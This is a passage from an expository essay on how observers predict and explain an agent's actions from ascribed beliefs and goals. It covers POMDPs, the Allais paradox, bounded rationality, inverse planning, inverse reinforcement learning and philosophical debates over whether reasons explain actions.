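An agent often has to act several times without being sure what state the world is in, and can learn more as it goes. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and what it might observe. It also gives the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, the probability of each observation afterwards, and a reward, which serves as the utility, for each action in each state.

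The agent keeps a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to every state of the world. After doing *a* and observing *o*, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new *P*(*s*′) = *P*(*o* given *s*′ and *a*) × Σ *P*(*s*′ given *s* and *a*) × old *P*(*s*) / *P*(*o* given *a*)

The sum gives the probability that the action led to *s*′. The factor before it raises or lowers that probability according to how likely the observation is in *s*′. A policy assigns an action to each belief state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

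In Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent can act twice and initially assigns a probability of 0.7 to the tiger being on the left.

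We can work out its policy backwards. With one action left and a probability *q* that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 10*q* − 100(1 − *q*). This beats listening, which is worth −1, only if *q* is above 0.9. With two actions left and *q* at 0.7, opening that door would be worth −23, so the agent listens. If it hears the tiger on the left, its new probability is

(0.85 × 0.7) / (0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3) = 0.93

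and it opens the right-hand door. If it hears the tiger on the right, the probability falls to 0.29, which is too uncertain for either door, and it listens again. The expected total is 0.09. An observer who knows only the starting belief and the rewards can predict the first action, and can predict the second after hearing what the agent heard.

The same calculation handles partial knowledge, which the logics in the previous section treat as all or nothing. For example, a thief who is fairly sure of a safe's combination may try it before looking for better information.

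If the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each side and can go on indefinitely, its best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. A device could follow this policy with a counter, without storing any probabilities. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, can therefore ask when a physical system can be interpreted as solving such a problem.

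### The Allais paradox

All these derivations assume a fixed list of options, known possible outcomes, one stable utility function and enough computation to find the best action. They also assume that agents value an option by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by probability. The French economist Maurice Allais challenged this last assumption in 1953 with two choices between lotteries, each decided by drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets.

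| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| B | $500 million | nothing | $100 million |
| C | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| D | $500 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people would choose A over B, to be certain of a fortune, and D over C, because the chances of winning are similar and the prize is much bigger. But no utilities are consistent with both preferences. A and B have the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and on the first eleven tickets they differ exactly as C and D do. EU(A) − EU(B) therefore equals EU(C) − EU(D), whatever utilities someone assigns to the three sums.

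The softmax rule gives choosing A over B the same probability as choosing C over D, because the differences in expected utility are equal. So if most people choose A and most choose D, random error of this kind can't be the reason.

Researchers disagree about how often people do this. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and under some conditions it reverses. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices*, studied a related effect, also due to Allais, in which people switch preference when both lotteries' chances of winning shrink in the same proportion. Earlier researchers had asked subjects to put a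 value on each lottery and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that this method is biased, and using a test based on paired choices, they find that the effect is very common in existing data. The paradox therefore makes people's choices harder to predict, but an observer can't assume that everyone will show it in every version.

It is also unclear whether such choices reflect what people want or how hard the problem is. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) found that subjects misvalue a guaranteed payment described as "10% of $25" much as they misvalue a 10 per cent chance of $25. In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, Banki and colleagues (2025) attribute the result to the 75 per cent of subjects who made mistakes on comprehension questions. Oprea replied that some of their criticisms refute claims he never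 made.

Theorists have responded to Allais in several ways. The statistician Leonard Savage held that the preferences are irrational. He may be right about how people ought to choose, but that doesn't help an observer predict what they will choose. The philosopher Lara Buchak adds a parameter for the agent's attitude to risk, which permits the Allais preferences, but the observer then has to estimate that parameter too. Others redescribe the outcomes so that winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune includes disappointment, which makes it worse than simply winning nothing.

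The redescription is plausible here, but John Broome pointed out that if theorists may redescribe outcomes freely, they can make any preferences fit the theory, so it rules nothing out. He proposed allowing a distinction between outcomes only if it justifies preferring one to the other. The theory then rules out some preferences again, but an observer needs a view about what justifies a preference before making any prediction.

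### Limited computation

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon doubted that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity. His remarks also count against the other four assumptions. When he gave friends and students a problem with a fixed list of risky options, they tried to invent safer ones. The theory doesn't account for consequences that nobody anticipated. Experience can change utilities, since an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. In a middle-game chess position, the next eight moves by each player can go in about 10²⁴ ways, which is too many to examine.

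Even in the tiger problem, which has only three actions and two observations, the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. A complete plan specifies a first action and then another action for each thing the agent might hear. There are 27 such plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Good algorithms discard most of them early, but an ordinary person's problems have far more actions and observations.

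Simon proposed that people set an *aspiration level* and take the first option that reaches it. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. If he receives offers of $14,000, $16,000 and $25,000 in that order, he sells for $16,000 and never hears the third. To maximise his expected price, he would have to compare each offer with what he could expect to get by waiting, which requires the probabilities of all future offers. Simon's seller doesn't need these probabilities, and neither does an observer who predicts the sale from his aspiration level and the offers as they arrive.

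Prediction is harder when the environment doesn't fix the order in which options are found. A chess player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without looking for another, and Simon concedes that no theory predicts which one a player will find first. He also suggests that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so an observer who is free to adjust the level after the fact can explain any sale.

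*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) connects bounded rationality with the softmax rule. If we know only that an agent's average reward falls short of the best possible by some tolerated amount, the softmax is the distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions, and *b* falls as the tolerated shortfall grows. In the umbrella example, *b* = 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.27. The paper calls the two ideas equivalent, but this holds only for its definition of satisficing. Simon's seller rejects $14,000 every time, and the offer he accepts depends on the order in which offers arrive, but the softmax rule doesn't account for order.

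Another way to keep expected utility is to add a penalty for thinking. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), an agent starts with a probability for each action, which we can think of as its habits, and incurs a penalty for moving away from these probabilities. In Pitis's form of this trade-off, the probability of an action is proportional to its starting probability times exp(*b* × EU). If the woman habitually carries an umbrella one time in five, then at *b* = 1 and a rain probability of 0.4 she carries it with probability 0.40. Unlike the plain softmax rule, this model can describe someone who usually chooses the action with lower expected utility, but the observer has to know her habits as well as *b*.

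Simon objected to a similar idea, an optimal amount of searching, because an organism doesn't generally know what its searches will cost. An observer can avoid this objection by claiming only that the agent behaves as if it took the costs into account. But the costs are then numbers the observer chooses to fit the behaviour, and they help predict behaviour only if they stay fixed from one choice to the next. Suppose the woman carries her umbrella on 73 per cent of the days when she thinks the probability of rain is 0.4. With the original utilities and no habit, *b* is 1, and she should carry it on 95 per cent of the days when she thinks the probability is 0.6. If she carries it on only half of those days, no positive value of *b* fits both figures. Adding a fixed habit doesn't help, because it can't make her carry the umbrella less often as rain becomes more likely.

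## Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

The derivations so far began with attitudes that someone had already ascribed, such as the seller's intention to send the parcel or the woman's belief that the probability of rain is 0.4. Observers seldom know these attitudes at the outset. They see what a person or program does, and have to infer what it believes and wants before they can predict anything else.

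Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour is easy to do badly, because almost any behaviour fits several ascriptions. Suppose an observer has seen a woman carry her umbrella every day for a rainy week. He could say that she wants to stay dry, that she likes the look of the umbrella, or that she is afraid of dogs and wants to fend them off. All three fit what he has seen. But if the next day is certain to be sunny, only the first implies that she will leave the umbrella at home. An ascription gains support when it correctly predicts behaviour that the observer didn't use to arrive at it.

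### Representation theorems

One approach is to work out which patterns of preference would determine an agent's probabilities and utilities. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, then there is some assignment of probabilities and utilities under which the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s, for lotteries with known probabilities. Their axioms require that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. In that case, some mixture of X and Z must be exactly as good to the agent as Y. The agent's preference between two lotteries must also stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. People who choose A and D in Allais's problem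 violate this last axiom.

The theorem also gives a way to measure utility, on a scale where only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. We can set them by assigning a utility of 10 to staying dry without an umbrella and 0 to getting wet. If the woman is indifferent between carrying her umbrella and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of staying dry without it and a 30 per cent chance of getting wet, then carrying it has a utility of 7.

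In 1926, Frank Ramsey showed how to measure both beliefs and utilities from a person's preferences. He began with an event that the person considers as likely as not. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, but doesn't mind whether she gets tea on heads and coffee on tails or the other way round. If she doesn't care about the coin itself, her degree of belief in heads must be one half. Ramsey used such an event to compare differences in utility, and then used the utilities to measure other beliefs. If she is indifferent between a certain outcome with a utility of 7 and a bet that gives her a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, her degree of belief that it will stay dry is 0.7.

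In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a full theorem in which neither the probabilities nor the utilities are known in advance. He described an act as assigning an outcome to every possible state of the world. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, implies that if someone would prefer one act to another whether she knew it would rain or knew it wouldn't, she also prefers it when she doesn't know. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its unit and zero point.

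These guarantees require far more evidence than an observer can collect. Savage's agent has preferences between all possible acts, including some that nobody could perform, such as an act that leaves her soaked by rain even if it doesn't rain. An observer sees only the choices she faces. The theorem also doesn't show that she calculates anything, and its uniqueness result holds only among descriptions that use expected utility. A different decision rule might fit the same choices with different probabilities or utilities.

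### Ascribing beliefs to a program

An observer who wants to predict a robot usually has a record of its movements but not its full preferences. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1995), in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, devised a procedure for this situation. They describe the robot by its beliefs, its utilities and a decision criterion (a rule for choosing under uncertainty). Its beliefs are the set of situations it treats as plausible, without probabilities. A common criterion is *maximin*, which selects the plan whose worst plausible outcome is best. Their rationality assumption, the "agency hypothesis", is that the robot always follows a plan that its criterion ranks highest.

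The observer takes the utilities and the criterion as given and looks for beliefs that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's example, a robot has to find a can that is at A, B or C, three places ordered from left to right. It can recognise the can from two metres away, and it prefers shorter paths. One plan is to go to A, 11 metres away, and then 4 metres further to B if the can isn't there. Its utility is 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. If the robot uses maximin and considers only those two places plausible, it values the plan at 15.

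Suppose the robot sets off along the left-hand side. If it considered only one place plausible, it would head straight there. If it considered all three plausible, it would do better to take a path along the middle, and if it considered only B and C plausible, it would keep further to the right. The observer therefore ascribes to the robot the belief that the can is at A or B, and predicts that it will keep going until it is close enough to see which. If the robot then sees the can at B, the observer removes A from its ascribed beliefs and predicts a right turn.

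The second prediction also depends on how beliefs change. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that an agent keeps every situation it thought plausible unless a new observation rules it out. They prove that this rule restricts the observer very little. If he can ascribe beliefs at the start, and again whenever an observation rules out everything the agent thought plausible, he can ascribe beliefs that follow the rule throughout. However, the rule doesn't determine what the agent will believe after such a surprise. If there were ten places for the can and the robot found it at neither A nor B, the observer would have to wait for the robot to move before ascribing new beliefs.

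The procedure also needs the right decision criterion. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, give a case in which four criteria choose four different actions from the same utilities:

| Action | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Criterion that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | Minmax regret |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | Competitive ratio |
| 3 | 30 | 21 | Maximin |
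| 4 | 70 | 1 | Maximax |

Maximax selects the action with the best possible outcome. Minmax regret selects the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an action's utility in a state and the highest utility available in that state. The competitive ratio does the same with ratios instead of differences.

An observer cannot tell from an agent's choices alone whether it uses maximin, minmax regret or the competitive ratio. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that any set of choices that fits one of these criteria also fits the other two, with different utilities. In the table, action 1 has regrets of 10 and 11. If we replace every utility with minus its regret, action 1 has utilities of −10 and −11, and maximin now selects it because every other action has a worse minimum. The observer can therefore describe the agent either as a pessimist or as hating missed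 opportunities, and its choices fit both descriptions.

A description in terms of maximin still rules out some behaviour, even though it can't be told apart from its two rivals. Suppose an agent prefers one action to another when it knows only that the can is at A or B, and also when it knows only that the can is at B or C. All four criteria imply that it still prefers that action when all three places are possible. An agent that maximises expected utility can violate this condition, because B contributes to both of the first two preferences but counts only once in the third.

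### Inverse planning

Instead of looking for beliefs and goals that make an agent's behaviour exactly optimal, an observer can ask how probable the behaviour would be under each goal. This approach, *inverse planning*, starts with a model of how an agent with a given goal would act and reverses it with Bayes' rule. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand one another. In their model,

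*P*(goal given actions and environment) ∝ *P*(actions given goal and environment) × *P*(goal given environment)

The first factor on the right comes from a planner that follows the softmax rule, so it usually takes an efficient route but sometimes makes mistakes. The second is the prior, the probability the observer gives the goal before seeing any actions.

Suppose a man comes to a fork in a path. The left branch gets him to a bakery in 3 minutes and a chemist's in 5, and the right branch gets him to the bakery in 5 and the chemist's in 3. If each minute lowers his utility by 1 and *b* is 1, he goes left with probability 0.88 if he wants the bakery and 0.12 if he wants the chemist's. An observer who at first thinks the two goals equally likely raises the probability of the bakery to 0.88 after seeing him go left. If the man reaches a second fork with the same travel times, the observer predicts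 that he will go left again with probability 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79. If he does, the observer raises the probability of the bakery to 0.98.

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible destinations, A, B and C. They told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of these destinations. The maze contained a wall, which sometimes had a gap the alien could pass through. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien arrived. Participants then chose the most likely destination and rated the others relative to it on a nine-point scale.

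The researchers compared these ratings with four models. The first assumed a single fixed goal, the second allowed the goal to change along the way, and the third allowed a detour to a subgoal. The fourth was a simple heuristic that used only the alien's latest step and took its goal to be whatever it had just moved towards.

When the wall was solid, an alien that walked round it could have been heading for A or B, and participants gave the two similar ratings. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B, participants who saw the alien walk round the wall rated B much lower, presumably because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. If the alien then turned towards B anyway, they quickly switched to B. A model with a single fixed goal can explain such a path only as random error. The model that allowed the goal to change matched participants' ratings best, with a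 prior probability of 0.25 that the goal changes after any step. The latest-step heuristic is the same model with its parameter for goal changes set to 1, and it fit less well, so participants were also taking account of the earlier part of the path.

The experiment measured how people ascribe goals, not whether their ascriptions are correct. It also made the problem easier than usual, because participants knew that the aliens had goals and knew the three candidates, and the models assumed that an alien's beliefs about the maze were true. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do in new situations, which is a better test of the ascriptions.

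Baker, Saxe, Tenenbaum and Julian Jara-Ettinger extended the method to beliefs in 2017. Participants watched a student look for lunch on a campus where a building hid one of two parking spots for food trucks. In one scene he walks past a Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The natural interpretation is that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building. Neither the desire nor the belief alone would explain the detour, so the observer has to infer them together.

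### Trading beliefs against utilities

Inferring beliefs and goals together is harder because a change in one can cancel the effect of a change in the other. The woman with the umbrella thought the probability of rain was 0.4, and getting wet had a utility of 0, so leaving the umbrella at home was worth 6. If she thinks the probability is 0.2 but getting wet has a utility of −10, leaving it is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10, which is also 6. Carrying it is worth 7 in both cases, so she makes the same choice, and the softmax rule gives her the same chance of making a mistake. An observer can't tell from her choices whether she thinks rain is more likely or dislikes getting wet more. Any probability of rain *p* and utility of getting wet *w* give the same result if *p* × (10 − *w*) = 4.

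Ramsey's bets can help us infer a person's beliefs. Suppose she can choose between a prize if it rains and a 30 per cent chance of the same prize whatever the weather. She should bet on rain if her probability of rain is 0.4, and take the other offer if it is 0.2. This inference works only if the prize is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. If the prize is a taxi fare worth 8/3 times as much to her in the rain, she will bet on rain even if her probability of rain is 0.2, just as she would with a probability of 0.4 and a prize whose value didn't depend on the weather. If rain increased the utility of everything in the same proportion, no choice could distinguish these two combinations of probability and utility. Savage obtained a unique probability function by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs.

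The same problem arises without probabilities. Brafman and Tennenholtz considered adding a ranking of situations by plausibility to their decision criteria, so that agents could ignore the less plausible ones. If the observer can choose the utilities, the ranking adds nothing, because any pattern of choices that can be described with the ranking can also be described without it. The ranking becomes informative only if the observer has fixed the utilities in advance.

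*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) builds the connection between beliefs and goals into its mathematics. It describes an agent by the environment the agent supposedly believes it is in and a success signal that the agent may never see. The agent's goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. McGregor et al. note that this makes the goal and the believed environment hard to separate.

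One consequence is that the same behaviour can fit different accounts of how an agent's beliefs change. Suppose a man wants at least one of two letters to reach a friend, who he thinks is at home with probability 0.6 and at her office with probability 0.4. He sends the first letter to her home and has to address the second without learning whether the first reached her. He should send it to the office, because the second letter matters only if the first one missed her. He then acts as if he were certain that she isn't at home. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update an ideal agent's ascribed beliefs in this way, by assuming at each step that the agent hasn't yet succeeded. They also show that the observer can use ordinary Bayesian updating if he defines success differently, here by counting the second letter as a success only if the first one missed. The man's probability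 that his friend is at home then stays at 0.6, and he still sends the second letter to the office.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists study a version of this problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an observer infers a reward function (the reward for each action in each state) from an agent's behaviour. The observer usually knows the environment and assumes that the agent's policy is optimal or nearly so.

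This is not enough to identify the rewards. If every action always has a reward of zero, all policies have the same total reward, so every policy is optimal. An observer can therefore describe any system as a perfectly rational agent that doesn't care what happens. McGregor and colleagues prove a similar result for their own framework, in which every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a system is the *only* optimal one for some such description if and only if it is deterministic. That description then determines the system's behaviour completely, but many other descriptions may fit the same behaviour.

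*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) summarises two sources of ambiguity that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) distinguished. Some reward functions differ only by a constant or a change of scale, which is harmless. Others differ in substance but make the same behaviour optimal in the environment the observer has seen. The man who went left might have been going to the bakery or to a house just beyond it, and closing the road between the two would help to show which. In general, an observer can resolve this second kind of ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

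Armstrong and Mindermann add a third source of ambiguity, which remains no matter how many environments the observer sees. Real agents make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer how they plan as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann represent how an agent plans, including all its biases and limitations, as a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer knows the policy and wants to recover the planner and the reward function that produced it.

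Without further assumptions, this is impossible. For any reward function there is a planner that returns the observed policy, since a planner can ignore its input and always return that policy. The woman with the umbrella might:

- want to stay dry, and plan well;
- want to get wet, and always choose the action that serves this goal worst;
- want nothing, and carry the umbrella on certain days out of habit; or
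- want only to do exactly what she does in each situation, and succeed perfectly.

The pairs describe the same policy, so they predict the same actions. But someone who wants to help her would offer her a lift in the rain if the first pair were right, and hide her umbrella if the second were. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if a helper knows nothing about the true reward function, then for any policy it follows, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half of the largest possible loss.

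Scientists routinely choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, even though the first description may seem obviously simpler. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description.

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy also generate it, by applying one to the other. The shortest program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
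2. We can turn a program for the policy into one of the degenerate pairs by adding very little. For example, we can add "and the reward is always zero", or "and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 otherwise".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest that fit.
4. We can turn any pair into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back. This also adds very little, so a person's true goals and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

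The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these small additions are short to write. Someone could design a language in which the true pair had the shortest program, but they would first have to know which pair was true.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain judgements about what counts as a mistake, which aren't in the policy. They cite research by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. They admit that this part of their case is mostly qualitative, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the reasonable pair is as simple as any other, simplicity gives the observer no reason to prefer it to its opposite.

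The result is less of a problem for prediction, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and so has nothing left to predict. Real observers see a small sample of behaviour and have to predict the rest. "She wants to stay dry and plans well" may predict it accurately, even if "she wants to get wet and plans perversely" would give exactly the same predictions.

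### Assumptions about error

Watching the agent in more varied situations won't separate a goal from its opposite, because a planner that always works against the opposite goal would act the same way in every situation. The observer has to assume something about the agent's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as rational behaviour and can't come from observation alone.

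Even a weak assumption about how often an agent errs can greatly affect what we can infer about its goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), a paper mainly about calculating the probability that a system is an agent, models an agent that errs with probability *ε* and otherwise takes a best action. It treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any behaviour is observed. Suppose the woman carries her umbrella on each of ten days when carrying it is the best way to stay dry and leaving it is the best way to get wet. Under this model, the probability of her behaviour is 1/11 whether she wants to stay dry or get wet, because the model allows for an agent that always errs. With only two actions, her behaviour supports both goals equally, whatever she does. If we assume instead that she errs less than half the time, carrying the umbrella on all ten days is strong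 evidence that she wants to stay dry. The softmax rule makes a similar assumption when *b* is positive.

That assumption is wrong for people with systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as failing to plan far ahead. This can prevent an observer from concluding that someone who repeatedly gives in to temptation must want the results. But it works only for the biases the observer includes, and the observer still has to decide what counts as a bias.

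Another approach is to learn how an agent plans from cases where its goal is known, and then assume that it plans the same way elsewhere. For example, an observer who has watched someone play many games of chess to win can see how far ahead she looks and which threats she misses, and use this to interpret her behaviour in a game whose rules he doesn't know. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work in which a program learns a planner partly in this way. But someone has to supply the known goals, and the agent may plan differently in different tasks.

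People often agree about what someone wants and when she is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, since observed behaviour alone doesn't determine either. Asking the agent wouldn't remove the need for these assumptions, because her answer is another action. An observer who takes it as evidence of what she wants assumes that she knows her own goals and is trying to report them truthfully.

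## Whether deriving an action explains it

Suppose an observer ascribes the right beliefs and goals to a seller, derives that he will post a parcel, and then watches him post it. The derivation has predicted the action. The case for saying that it also explains the action has three premises:

1. To explain an event is to derive it from a law and the conditions that held beforehand.
2. The agent's beliefs and goals are conditions of this kind.
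3. The rationality premise, that agents act on their beliefs and goals, is a law.

If these are true, deriving an action from beliefs and goals explains it. Philosophers have disputed all of them.

### Derivations that explain nothing

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the classic defence of the first premise, the deductive model of explanation, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965). Saying that a lump of butter melted because it was in a hot frying pan leaves out a law about when butter melts. If the law is added, the melting follows logically. Hempel thought such omissions harmless, like the steps mathematicians skip in a proof. He also accepted laws that only make an event probable, so the softmax rule, under which better actions are more probable, could serve in a statistical explanation.

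Hempel required an answer to "why did it happen?" to give good grounds for believing that it did happen. An example usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger shows that giving such grounds isn't enough to explain something. When the sun is 53 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 8 metres high casts a shadow 6 metres long on level ground. The length of the shadow follows from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this derivation explains the shadow. But the height of the pole follows just as rigorously from the length of the shadow and the same two facts, even though the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that high.

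Derivations about agents can also run backwards, from an action to a belief. The woman with the umbrella carries it only when she thinks the probability of rain is above 0.3, so if she is carrying it today, an observer can infer that she thinks the probability is above 0.3. But carrying the umbrella is not the reason she believes this.

Wesley Salmon, another critic of the deductive model, gave this example. No man who regularly takes contraceptive pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes his wife's pills, so he doesn't become pregnant. The generalisation is true and the conclusion follows, but the pills make no difference. An agent's beliefs and goals can also make no difference to what happens, as when a car brakes by itself just before the driver would have braked.

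A derivation may also explain less than it seems to. In 1870 Bismarck edited a telegram from the King of Prussia so that the French would take it as an insult and declare war. In his memoirs he gave his reasons, including Prussia's honour, the readiness of its army and the hope that a national war would bring the German states together. Hempel points out that these reasons explain, at most, why Bismarck chose to edit the telegram once he had thought of it, not why he thought of it. Derivations in decision theory have the same limit, because they start from a list of the agent's options.

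The usual response to the flagpole and pill examples is to require that the conditions bring about the event. The pole blocks the light, which produces the shadow, but the shadow doesn't affect the pole. Under this requirement, beliefs and goals explain an action only if they are among its causes or have some similarly close connection with it, and a valid derivation can't establish that.

### Norms and laws

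William Dray, a philosopher of history, thought that explanations of actions don't need laws. In his view, a historian explains what someone did by reconstructing that person's reasoning and showing that the action was the thing to have done, given how the person saw the situation. The general premise is a "principle of action" of the form "in a situation of this type, the thing to do is X". This principle is a norm, and it remains true even if people often fail to do X.

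Hempel replied that this is exactly why it can't explain. If the thing to do in the seller's situation was to post the parcel, it follows that posting it would have been rational. It doesn't follow that he posted it. Hempel therefore added a premise about the agent and replaced the norm with a generalisation:

- The agent was in a situation of type C.
- The agent was a rational agent.
- In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do X.
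- Therefore, the agent did X.

The "situation" includes the agent's beliefs and goals, so this is the parcel derivation in a more general form.

Dray's account also assumes that each situation has a single rational thing to do. Hempel imagines a person who can draw one ball from either of two urns and keep it. The first urn holds platinum and lead balls and the second holds gold and silver, both in unknown proportions. Someone who guards against the worst outcome draws from the second urn, because he will get at least silver. Someone who hopes for the best draws from the first. Neither choice is clearly more rational, yet we can explain each by describing the chooser as cautious or bold. The explanation depends on how the person tends to choose, whether or not he chooses well.

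Dray was right that explaining an action by the agent's reasons shows why the agent thought it worth doing, while an explanation of why butter melts doesn't need to show anything similar. But Hempel's reply seems to me to show that the norm doesn't help explain why the action occurred.

### Law or definition

If the rationality premise is a generalisation about how agents behave, someone should be able to state it. *Paul M. Churchland, as ações intencionais* (1993) describes the dispute that followed as one over whether explanations from reasons are a class of their own or have the same logical form as those in the empirical sciences. Paul Churchland took the second view in *The Logical Character of Action-Explanations* (1970), and tried to write the law down. In outline, a person does A if:

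- he wants some outcome;
- he believes that doing A is a way to bring it about in the circumstances;
- he knows of no other way that he likes as much or more;
- he has no other want that overrides this one;
- he knows how to do A; and
- he is able to do A.

These conditions deal with the thief who doesn't know the safe's combination, because he doesn't believe that those particular numbers will open it. They also deal with the seller who could deliver his parcel in three ways, because he has to prefer one of them. If he likes two ways equally, the law doesn't apply to either.

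The law still has exceptions. *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* (2007) mentions a person who gets distracted from her goal and one who has a sudden brain haemorrhage, and adds that nobody can say precisely where the list ends. Philosophers therefore add "other things being equal" to the law. This risks making the law empty, because whenever someone doesn't do what she wants, the failure could be put down to other things not being equal.

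Hempel's comparison with gases suggests how to avoid this. No real gas exactly obeys the simple laws relating pressure, volume and temperature, but many come close, and more complicated laws explain much of the difference. An idealised law of rational action could be respectable in the same way if observers could explain departures from it independently. Hempel mentions haste, fatigue and emotional strain, which an observer can often detect before the agent acts irrationally. But psychology has nothing as exact as the equations for real gases, so this is still mostly a hope.

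Another worry is that Churchland's condition about overriding wants could make the law true by definition. Suppose a man says he wants to leave a party, could easily leave, and stays. An observer can always say that some other want was stronger, and if he says so every time, nothing could show the law to be false. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts something close to this. He calls the rule that an animal does what it thinks will get it what it wants "so right that it is analytic", meaning true because of what "thinks" and "wants" mean.

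Hempel saw that observers usually test whether someone has a goal by checking whether he does what would be rational if he had it, so the rationality premise seems to be part of the test. He answered that there can be good evidence for keeping the ascribed beliefs and goals and giving up the premise. An agent may overlook something he knows, forget part of what he wants, or make a logical slip. For example, a woman says that it is going to rain and that she mustn't get wet, answers the telephone, and walks out without her umbrella. A minute later she comes back for it, annoyed with herself, so it would be unreasonable to conclude that she had briefly wanted to get wet.

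The premise can therefore be false on a particular occasion, but it could hardly be false on most occasions, because an observer would then have no grounds for ascribing those beliefs and goals. Hempel compares the concepts of belief and goal to the concept of electric charge, which physicists can test for only by using a theory that connects charge with other quantities.

Even if the premise were true by definition, it wouldn't follow that reasons can't explain actions. *Functional Explanations* (2014) discusses an argument to the contrary. On this argument, if having certain reasons entails performing the action, the reasons and the action are conceptually connected. But according to a principle of Hume's, a cause and its effect must be logically distinct. The argument's conclusion is that reasons aren't causes and that psychology therefore needs its own model of explanation.

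Donald Davidson had answered a version of this argument in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A logical connection between the descriptions of two events doesn't prevent one event from causing the other. If a spark caused a fire, "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the spark still caused the fire. Similarly, "it dissolved because it was soluble and in water" is informative even if solubility is defined as a tendency to dissolve, because something else might have dissolved it.

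Davidson also doubted that explanations from reasons need a psychological law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he held that there are no strict deterministic laws for predicting or explaining mental events. On his view, a reason and an action still fall under some strict law, but only when described in other terms, presumably physical ones. An observer can know that a reason caused an action without knowing that law, just as a driver can know that ice made her car skid without knowing the physics of friction. Davidson rejects the third premise of the argument but accepts its conclusion that reasons explain actions, because he thinks reasons are causes.

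### People who reason badly

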